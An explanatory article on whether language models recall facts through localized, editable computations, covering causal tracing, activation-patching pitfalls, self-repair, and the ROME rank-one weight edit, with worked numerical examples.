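# Are localized, editable computations the mechanism by which language models recall facts?

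## What does it mean to say that a fact is recalled by a localized, editable computation?

A language model recalls a fact when it produces one that it learned in training and that its prompt does not contain. For example, a GPT model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The answer has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, ask which parameters store the fact and which steps of the computation retrieve it.

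Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known answer in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They reported evidence that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". This means that a small part of the network recalls a fact, and that changing that part changes what the model recalls. They first traced which internal states matter for a correct answer. They then edited the weights at the location they had traced so that the model would, for example, put the Space Needle in Paris. They took the success of such edits as confirmation that they had found where the model stores its facts. Researchers still dispute whether a successful edit can confirm that, and much of the dispute is about what "localized" means.

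### How a transformer completes the prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT, first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the example has six. "Space" and "Needle" form the subject, and "Needle" is the subject's last token. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as the residual stream. A layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, and what it has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Meng and colleagues write this as

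$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of the layer's two components. The term $a$ comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The term $m$ comes from the MLP module (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called the feed-forward layer), which processes each token position separately. The prediction comes from the last layer at the last token, here "downtown". For the model to answer "Seattle", something about the Space Needle therefore has to travel from "Needle" to "downtown", and only attention can carry it.

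In a GPT model, the computation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it. The computation at "Needle" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is in downtown" or asks for the tower's height or architect. An MLP module at "Needle" can at most supply properties of the Space Needle in general, and some later step has to pick out the city.

The residual stream at "Needle" is an activation, a value that the model computes anew for each prompt. The matrices inside the MLP module are weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. Replacing an activation therefore alters only one run of the model, while changing a weight alters the model itself. Researchers can "localize" recall to activations or to weights, and evidence about activations does not automatically apply to weights.

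In this literature, a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit is meant to replace o with a new object o*, such as Paris.

### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on tracing experiments, mainly in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each MLP module in the middle layers receives an input that encodes the subject and outputs memorized properties of that subject. The outputs of successive middle layers accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the high layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. Under this hypothesis, recall happens in the MLP modules, at middle layers, while the model processes the subject's last token. In the example, middle-layer MLP modules add "Seattle", along with much other information about the tower, to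 the stream at "Needle", and attention heads in higher layers copy it to "downtown".

They also conjectured that "any fact could be equivalently stored in any one of the middle MLP layers". No middle layer would have a special role, and the order of the middle layers wouldn't matter. They based this on a finding by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*. BERT is an older transformer that fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer version to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then swapped neighbouring layers. Accuracy was 80.14% before the swaps and dropped by only about 2% on average, though swapping layers that were farther apart generally did more harm.

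The layer-swapping result is weak evidence about where GPT models store facts, because the task was sentence inference and both layers still run after a swap. *No Free Swap* (2026), a later paper on layer redundancy, measures the effects of both exchanging two layers and substituting one for the other. In every pairing tested, the exchange changed the output no more than the substitution did, and in some deep, well-trained models it changed the output much less. A model can therefore tolerate a new order of layers even though one layer cannot replace another, and the claim that two layers are equally suited to storing a fact is closer to a claim that one can replace the other.

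The conjecture also makes it harder to use edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact. If any middle layer could hold any fact equally well, writing "Paris" into one layer and getting "Paris" out shows only that the layer can hold such a fact, and training may have stored the original answer, "Seattle", in a different layer.

The hypothesis still guides practice. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that MEMIT, an editing method that spreads each change over several layers, uses a range of middle layers taken from the 2022 tracing result. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which re-examines a later editing method, words the hypothesis more cautiously, saying that models store facts in a "distributed but partially localizable form".

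### Where the idea came from

The view of MLP modules as a memory is older than the hypothesis. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a module, which consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function $f$ between them, has almost the same form as a key-value store. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input $x$ is

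$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches it. The module adds each value $v_i$, a row of the second matrix, to its output in proportion to that match. A key that matched "Space Needle", paired with a value that made "Seattle" a more likely output, would store the example fact.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a trained 16-layer language model and gave annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as a shared last word, and in the upper layers mostly topics, such as television shows. The researchers also checked whether the word each value favoured most was the word that followed its key's top fragment. In the upper layers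 the two matched in up to 3.5% of cases, a small share but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of the examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in the layer. The study examined patterns of text and did not test facts as such, but its finding that many small contributions combine into one output gives little reason to expect a single entry for the Space Needle. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value reading as one interpretation of the module, in which keys respond to an input and their values add up to what the module retrieves.

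In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended this work from patterns to facts. In a 12-layer BERT, they scaled each MLP neuron's activation from zero up to its normal value and added up how sensitive the probability of the correct answer was to that activation along the way. They used the term "knowledge neurons" for those that scored high across differently worded prompts for the same fact, and found an average of 4.13 per fact. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. They also tried to update facts by rewriting the value vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited randomly chosen neurons.

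The neurons clearly contribute to the answer, but a 29% cut leaves most of its probability intact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that manipulating such neurons shifts output probabilities but seldom changes the answer. They also point out that Dai and colleagues place facts in the topmost layers, while Meng and colleagues place them in the middle layers. This disagreement may come partly from where each group looked. Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, while Meng and colleagues' 2022 hypothesis concerns the subject's last token.

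Meng and colleagues also treat an MLP module as a key-value memory, but their key is the pattern of activity across all the module's neurons rather than a single neuron. The module's second weight matrix $W$ maps this key $k$ to a value $v$, so that $Wk \approx v$. The whole matrix acts as one associative memory for many facts, so no single neuron has to be dedicated to the Space Needle.

### Four claims under one phrase

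"A localized, editable computation recalls the fact" can mean at least four things, ordered here from weakest to strongest. In each case, the site is a middle-layer MLP module as it processes "Needle".

- The mediation claim is that the site carries information the model needs in order to answer "Seattle".
- The storage claim is that the weights of the site hold the link between the Space Needle and Seattle.
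- The replacement claim is that an edit to those weights removes that link from the model and puts the new one in its place.
- The whole-mechanism claim is that the site is the complete retrieval mechanism, the full sequence of computations by which an unedited model gets from the prompt to the stored object.

The mediation claim can be true even if the storage claim is false. Suppose the middle layers at "Needle" only combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of the tower, and the weights of a higher layer link the tower to Seattle. Damaging the state at "Needle" would then destroy the answer, and repairing it would bring the answer back, even though the middle-layer weights hold nothing about Seattle. The residual stream at any layer also contains everything that lower layers have added, so showing that its state matters does not show which weights produced the part that matters.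 *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) reports that tracing in Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, again gave strong effects for middle-layer MLP modules at the subject's last token, but also for attention in roughly the first five layers. It concludes that attention modules store facts too, but early attention would produce the same result if it merely gathered "Space" and "Needle" into one representation.

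Niu and colleagues raise a different objection to the storage claim. They argue that MLP weights contain "token expression patterns", regularities in which words occur together, and that these do not amount to knowledge. One of their criteria is symmetry, meaning that a model that has stored the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada should also be able to complete the sentence from the other end. Meng and colleagues concede that their edits are directional, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need two separate edits. How serious this objection is depends on what one requires of a stored fact. A link that runs only from subject to object is a weak form of knowledge, but it is enough for the storage claim as stated above.

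Even if the storage claim is true, the replacement claim may be false. If, as the hypothesis holds, several middle layers each add a share of "Seattle" to the stream at "Needle", an edit to one layer leaves the others' weights unchanged, so it can make the model answer "Paris" only by outweighing what they add. The edit would then suppress the original fact without removing it from the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that edits made with MEMIT and with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, do work this way. They trained a single mask that switches off a small part of the edited weights, then applied it to edits that were not used in training. In 68% to 82% of cases, depending on model and method, the original object again became more probable than the new one. Because the same mask worked for many unrelated facts, it is very unlikely to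 have supplied the original answers itself.

Even if an edit replaces a fact completely, the edited site might carry out only one step of recall. The model would still need early attention to join "Space" with "Needle", and later attention heads to select the city from among the tower's properties and copy it to the position of "downtown". Meng and colleagues include this copying in their own account. Their hypothesis commits them to the claim that the site stores the fact, but not to the stronger claim that it is the whole mechanism of recall. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the subject usually has to pass through several layers, often with gaps between them, before the model can give the answer.

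A successful edit, after which the model answers "Paris", does not by itself establish any claim beyond the first. The edit could succeed even if the site had never stored "Seattle", because the altered weights would add "Paris" to the stream at "Needle" and later layers would pass it on. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may succeed because it intervenes at a stage the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored. Much of the literature nonetheless infers storage directly from successful edits. For instance, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites a series of probing and editing studies together as "strong empirical evidence" that MLP modules are a locus of factual storage.

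### Why it matters which claim holds

Changing a model's reply to one question requires only that a change at the site controls the output, not that any of the stronger claims hold. Correcting a fact requires more, because other answers depend on it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also name France as its country, and it will do so reliably only if the computation behind the second answer uses what the edit changed. *ACE* (2025) reports that ROME and MEMIT are much less effective on questions that chain several facts, especially when the edited fact concerns an intermediate entity that the question never names. One of its examples changes an athlete's sport and then asks for the country where his sport originated.

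Removing information from a model depends on the replacement claim being true. A developer who wants to take out a private address or a dangerous instruction gains little from suppressing it, since anyone with access to the weights may be able to undo the suppression. The usual test checks whether the edited model has stopped giving the old answer, but a model can pass whether the information was suppressed or removed.

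Reading a model's knowledge from its parts, rather than by asking it questions, depends first on the storage claim. An auditor could in principle find the link to Seattle in the site's weights if it is stored there. If the site only relays information, the auditor may be able to find the fact in its activations while a prompt is running, but not in its weights. Certifying that a model lacks a fact is even harder, because the fact could be absent from the site and still reach the output by another route. Hochman and colleagues found an alternative set of layers that could deliver the answer for about four facts in five, in both of their models. They found these routes by intervening in the computation, and they leave open whether either model uses them in ordinary operation.

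## How does causal tracing locate the recall of a fact, and what can it miss?

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit the model using an experiment they called causal tracing. They damaged the model's information about the subject, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how far each restoration brought back the correct answer. Because the experiment changes only activations, it bears most directly on the mediation claim, that the site carries information the model needs. It does not fully establish that claim.

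### The three runs

In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save the hidden state at every token and layer. They also record the probability of the correct answer, $\mathbb{P}[o]$.

The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space" and "Needle", the vectors that start the residual stream at those tokens. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The model still receives "is in downtown" intact but no longer has a usable subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$.

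The restored run uses the same noisy embeddings, but at one token $i$ and one layer $l$ the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual. They repeat this for each token and layer, which produces a map of how much each state can do for the answer. Two differences summarize the result:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

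$$\mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one hidden state raises it again.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50 (these numbers are invented). If restoring the state at "Needle" in layer 15 raises the probability to 0.40, that state's indirect effect is 0.30. If restoring the state at "is" in the same layer raises it only to 0.11, the indirect effect is 0.01. Restoring "Needle" in layer 14 might raise it to 0.38, an indirect effect of 0.28. The two effects at "Needle" add up to 0.58, more than the total effect, because the layer-15 state already includes most of what the layer-14 state contained. Indirect effects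 therefore can't be read as each layer's separate share of the recall.

### The early site in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs, and they give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15 of 48, a little under half of the total. (The paper's appendix puts the restored probability at this peak at 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. The two figures don't agree.)

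States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which was unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was the early site, a group of influential states in the middle layers at the subject's last token, well before the model produces its answer.

To find out which component was responsible, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP modules and attention separately. Restoring a single module's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect was 6.6 points for MLP modules and 1.6 for attention. At the prompt's last word, attention was more important, and restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 raised the answer's probability to 16.5%. This fits their hypothesis that MLP modules supply the subject's properties and attention later copies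 them to the end of the prompt.

### Severing the MLP modules

Even when restoring a state has a large effect, causal tracing doesn't show how the model uses that state. The clean state at "Needle" in a low layer might already contain the information needed for the answer, or it might contain only a good representation of the tower's name, which MLP modules in later layers then use to produce "Seattle".

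Meng and colleagues tested this by keeping the later MLP modules from responding to the restored state. They recorded the output of each MLP module at the token during the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state as before, but fixed the MLP outputs at that token at their recorded values. Any remaining effect had to reach the answer without a new MLP computation at that token.

The lowest layers lost their effect under this treatment, while the effect of higher layers hardly changed. Severing attention in the same way produced no such transition. The clean state in a low layer thus helps only if middle-layer MLP modules can process it, and most of that processing is complete by the higher layers.

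This is better evidence about computation than the original map, because it shows that the MLP modules process the subject rather than merely pass it along. It still doesn't show whether they look up "Seattle" or only assemble a representation of the tower, since both would produce the same transition. The MLP modules also computed the frozen outputs from a noisy subject, so these outputs may push the model towards some other answer, which could account for part of the lost effect.

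### Sufficiency and necessity

If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state is sufficient to recover the answer in an otherwise corrupted run, but the model may not need it in a clean run. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean values into a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, tests sufficiency, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests necessity. They stress that neither result implies the other.

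Suppose two middle-layer MLP modules can each supply "Seattle" by themselves. Restoring either one in a corrupted run is sufficient to bring the answer back, so causal tracing marks both. But neither module is necessary, because if one is corrupted in a clean run, the other still supplies the answer.

Restoration, by contrast, can miss parts of a computation that needs several pieces together. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. After both words are corrupted, restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's output does, so the trace identifies only the neuron. Corrupting the parts one at a time in a clean run shows that the head and both words also matter.

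The same example shows why a trace tends to mark the end of a chain of steps. A restored state includes the results of all the lower layers, so a strong effect at "Needle" in layer 15 can depend on earlier steps that the trace doesn't mark.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes inferring "the mechanism" from a patching result as a standard mistake. Calling a set of components the mechanism implies that they are necessary and that no others could produce the same result, but a successful patch establishes neither. For example, an appendix to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) introduces causal tracing as a way to identify where a network stores facts, but ends by saying that it finds the parts of a representation "sufficient to retrieve the correct output". The method measures only whether those parts are sufficient, which doesn't establish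 where the facts are stored.

### Self-repair

The obvious remedy is to remove a component from a clean run and check whether the model still gives the answer, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found a problem with this test too, in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. They removed one layer's contribution at a time by replacing the layer's output at the end of the prompt with outputs from 15 other prompts.

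They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and later layers are recomputed. In most layers and for most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

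When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, later layers compensated. Another attention layer further on often contributed more than before, and late MLP modules, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 2.0 to the score of "Seattle" would lower the score by only about 0.6. Someone who looked only at the drop would underestimate the layer's contribution by more than a factor of three.

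So a weak effect from removing a component doesn't show that the component is unimportant, and it can't by itself refute a trace. But the study took its measurements at the last token of the prompt, while the disputed MLP modules act at the subject's last token, so it doesn't establish whether later layers compensate as strongly for damage there. Dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so might teach it to cope with missing parts, can't explain the compensation in this model, which was trained without it.

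### Noise, metric and window

The size of the early site also depends on three choices in the experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied each one on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

They first replaced the subject with a similar one of equal length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. This gave 145 pairs of prompts in which both versions were ordinary text. When they restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, the peak near layer 16 was clear under noise but barely visible under replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement.

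Zhang and Nanda suspect that strong noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use, disrupting its machinery as well as removing information. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from a different task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the right name place an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Under noise, they place 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that normally steer this choice fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" when the prompt was corrupted by swapping a name, but recovered only about half of it when the prompt was corrupted with noise.

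If noise similarly disturbs the heads that carry a city from "Needle" to "downtown", an indirect effect could be too small as easily as too large. A restored state may also fit badly with the corrupted states around it, a risk that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among the limits of patching. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak under noise is an illusion, and they found that noise gave the flatter result on some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, another model. Part of the gap may come from what the two corruptions remove. A trace can only pick up information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum leaves the subject a famous European landmark, so the trace misses what the two landmarks share, whereas noise removes that information too.

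The second choice is the measure of success. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. The alternative is the logit difference, where a logit is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LD}(r, r') = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

Here $r$ is the correct answer and $r'$ is a wrong one, such as "Paris" and "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divided the summed effects of MLP modules at the subject's last token by the summed effects at its middle tokens. Under replacement, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Under noise, it was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger summed effect when noise was combined with logit difference.

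A calculation shows how this can happen. If only two answers compete, a logit difference of $d$ gives the correct one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Let $d$ be 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A state that moves $d$ to 2 recovers 75% of the gap in logits and about 90% of the gap in probability. A state that moves it to −2 recovers 25% in logits but only about 10% in probability. Probability exaggerates the difference between strong and weak sites, so a map drawn with it looks more localized. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already brought the probability close to zero, these components can't lower it much further. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) follows this advice. It adapts tracing to models that send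 each token through only some of their MLP parts, and it scores runs by the logit difference between the true object and CounterFact's false one.

The third choice is the number of layers restored together. The 6.6-point peak for MLP modules comes from restoring a window of ten layers, 13 to 22, centred on layer 17. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of three, five and ten layers and compared the effects with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The peaks for the windows were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, and restoring single layers gave only a weak peak.

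They suggest two causes. A window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, and several layers may together complete a step that none can complete alone. The second cause would fit the idea that middle layers accumulate a subject's properties. In either case, the 6.6 points measure the joint effect of ten layers and give little reason to single out layer 17.

### The original robustness checks

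Meng and colleagues had anticipated some of these doubts. They corrupted the token after the subject along with the subject, to test whether the early site appears only because it is at the last corrupted token. The effects shrank somewhat, but the site remained at the subject's last token. They also tried noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and uniform noise in place of Gaussian noise. Both gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was too small to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can recover the correct answer when the noise is just slightly weaker than in the original setting.

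The same traces on GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (334 million to 20 billion parameters) also showed strong effects from MLP modules at the subject's last token, although the effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers mattered more than it did in GPT-2 XL.

These checks make it unlikely that the early site is an artifact of one noise distribution or one model. They don't resolve Zhang and Nanda's objection, because every variant still adds noise to embeddings and measures probability. The evidence is therefore stronger for the existence of an early site than for the height or sharpness of its peak.

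### Facts that depart from the average

The averages also combine facts that behave differently. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective window of MLP layers separately for each prompt, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, close to the clean value of 27.0%. The best fixed location for all prompts gave 15.0%. Some of this difference is chance, because picking the best of many windows favours lucky results. The rest means that the most effective location varies from fact to fact, which matters for any editing method that uses the same layer for every fact.

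The paper's examples show some of the variation. For the maker of "Windows Media Player" and the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was the first word of the name. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame", which looks more like an inference from a French title than a memory of her death. For one musician, no group of MLP layers within the name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt. All of these answers were correct, so a set of correctly completed prompts will include some that the model gets right without recalling anything about the subject.

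### Traces of newer models

Researchers still use the method widely and have extended it beyond text. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies the three runs to SpiritLM, a model of text and speech. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in MLP modules, and a late site dominated by attention. The early peak was lower in the masked diffusion models, which the paper interprets as a sign that their recall is more distributed.

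Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tracing 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on 100 facts that each model completed correctly. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP modules at the subject's last token had the largest effect. Early attention also had strong effects in the smaller Qwen model that they present in detail and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. They conclude that these models store much of their factual knowledge in attention.

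Their severing experiment gave a different result. They restored a clean state, forced either the attention or the MLP modules back to their corrupted values in the layers where the effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Early component highlighted by restoration | Effect lost after severing attention | Effect lost after severing MLP |
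|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

By this measure all four models depend mainly on MLP modules. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness in severing, because information can get around a blocked attention layer by other paths. They therefore tried a harsher test, setting the output of five consecutive layers of attention or MLP modules to zero at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens resembled words that occur with the subject in Wikipedia. In the Qwen model and its DeepSeek relative, zeroing early attention greatly reduced this count. The pattern doesn't follow the model families exactly, since Llama 3.2 3B also had its largest drop when they zeroed early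 attention, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

All three tests also fit a simpler explanation, that early attention only gathers the subject's name for the MLP modules. Restoring early attention would then help because it delivers the missing word "Space" to "Needle". Severing it after restoring a clean state would do little because that state can already contain the word. Setting it to zero would do great damage because the MLP modules would receive "Needle" without "Space". If this explanation is right, the traces of Qwen are not evidence that the attention weights store facts.

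## How does a rank-one edit write a new fact, and what was its success taken to show?

Causal tracing changes activations, so it can't show by itself what the weights store. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP module so that the module responds differently to one subject. In GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18, close to the centre of the MLP effects in their traces. They wanted to insert an arbitrary new fact there and have the model give it even when the prompt was reworded, without changing its answers about other subjects. They argued that success "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms".

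### The matrix as a memory

ROME edits the module's second weight matrix, $W$. This matrix maps a key $k$, which is the activity of the module's neurons, to a value $v$, which is the module's output. ROME treats $W$ as a linear memory for many associations, with the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the matching values as the columns of $V$. The best such memory is the $W$ that minimizes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. The idea goes back to work on associative memory in the 1970s. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left $W$ at this optimum.

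An edit adds one new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

The new association has to hold exactly, while the old ones may shift a little.

### Choosing the key and the value

To place the Space Needle in Paris, the key has to match the pattern of neuron activity at "Needle". That pattern varies somewhat with the text before the name. The researchers therefore have the model generate short random passages, put the subject after each one, record the activity at the subject's last token, and take the average:

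$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $x_j$ is a random passage and $s$ is the subject. (The paper's appendix describes 20 passages, but its main text describes 50.) Averaging over the passages raised ROME's overall score on the researchers' own benchmark slightly, from 86.1 to 89.2. The key identifies only the subject, because the words "is in downtown" come after the subject.

The relation and the new object enter through the value. To find it, the researchers leave the weights alone, replace the module's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, and run the rest of the model. They then adjust $z$ step by step to reduce

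$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{P}_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

The first term shrinks as the new object $o^*$, "Paris", becomes a more probable completion of the prompt $p$. The second measures how much the trial vector changes the model's completions of $p'$, "Space Needle is a", and so discourages edits that change the model's description of what the Space Needle is. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05, which requires "Paris" to have an average probability of roughly 95% or more.

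This objective doesn't refer to "Seattle" or to where the model stores it. The search can return any vector that leads the later layers to produce "Paris", and that vector need not resemble what the model would have learned in training if the tower were actually in Paris.

### The update

With the key and the value in hand, the update follows from a few lines of algebra. An optimal memory satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. Requiring the new pair to hold exactly adds one term to the equation for the edited matrix:

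$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, gives

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the output the researchers want and the output the old matrix gives. The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column vector times a row vector. It can alter every entry of $W$, but for any key it only shifts the output along $\Lambda$, in proportion to the key's dot product with $C^{-1}k_*$.

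The keys that training stored are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors that the module produced on Wikipedia text. They sampled all kinds of tokens, not only names.

The formula also works if the matrix isn't a memory for facts. It gives the update that sends $k_*$ to $v_*$ while changing the layer's outputs on ordinary text as little as possible, and such an update can be defined for any linear map. The algebra therefore can't confirm the hypothesis, and the evidence has to come from how edited models behave.

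### A worked example

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the unedited layer returns each key unchanged, and let $k_* = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_* = (2, 0)$. The gap is $v_* - Wk_* = (1.4, -0.8)$. The denominator is $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, so $\Lambda$ equals the gap, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.4\\ -0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.84 & 1.12\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

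| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited key | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0) |
| (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to it | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (1, 0), overlapping with it | (1, 0) | (1.84, −0.48) |

The edit leaves another subject unaffected only if that subject's key has no overlap with the edited subject's key. If another Seattle landmark had the key (1, 0), the edit would push that landmark towards Paris too.

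The matrix $C$ limits this damage for keys that are common in ordinary text, where it would matter most. Suppose the first coordinate is much more active in such text than the second, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The shift for the key (1, 0) then falls to about a third of its previous size, while the shift for the rarer key (0, 1) grows by about 37%.

Suppose the first output coordinate is a score for "Paris", the second is a score for "Seattle", and the model's other layers add (0, 0.9). Before the edit, "Seattle" wins by 1.7 to 0.6. After it, "Paris" wins by 2 to 0.9, even though the other layers still add 0.9 to the score for "Seattle". "Paris" would still win, by 2 to 1.7, if the edit also left this layer's own score for "Seattle" unchanged, with $v_* = (2, 0.8)$.

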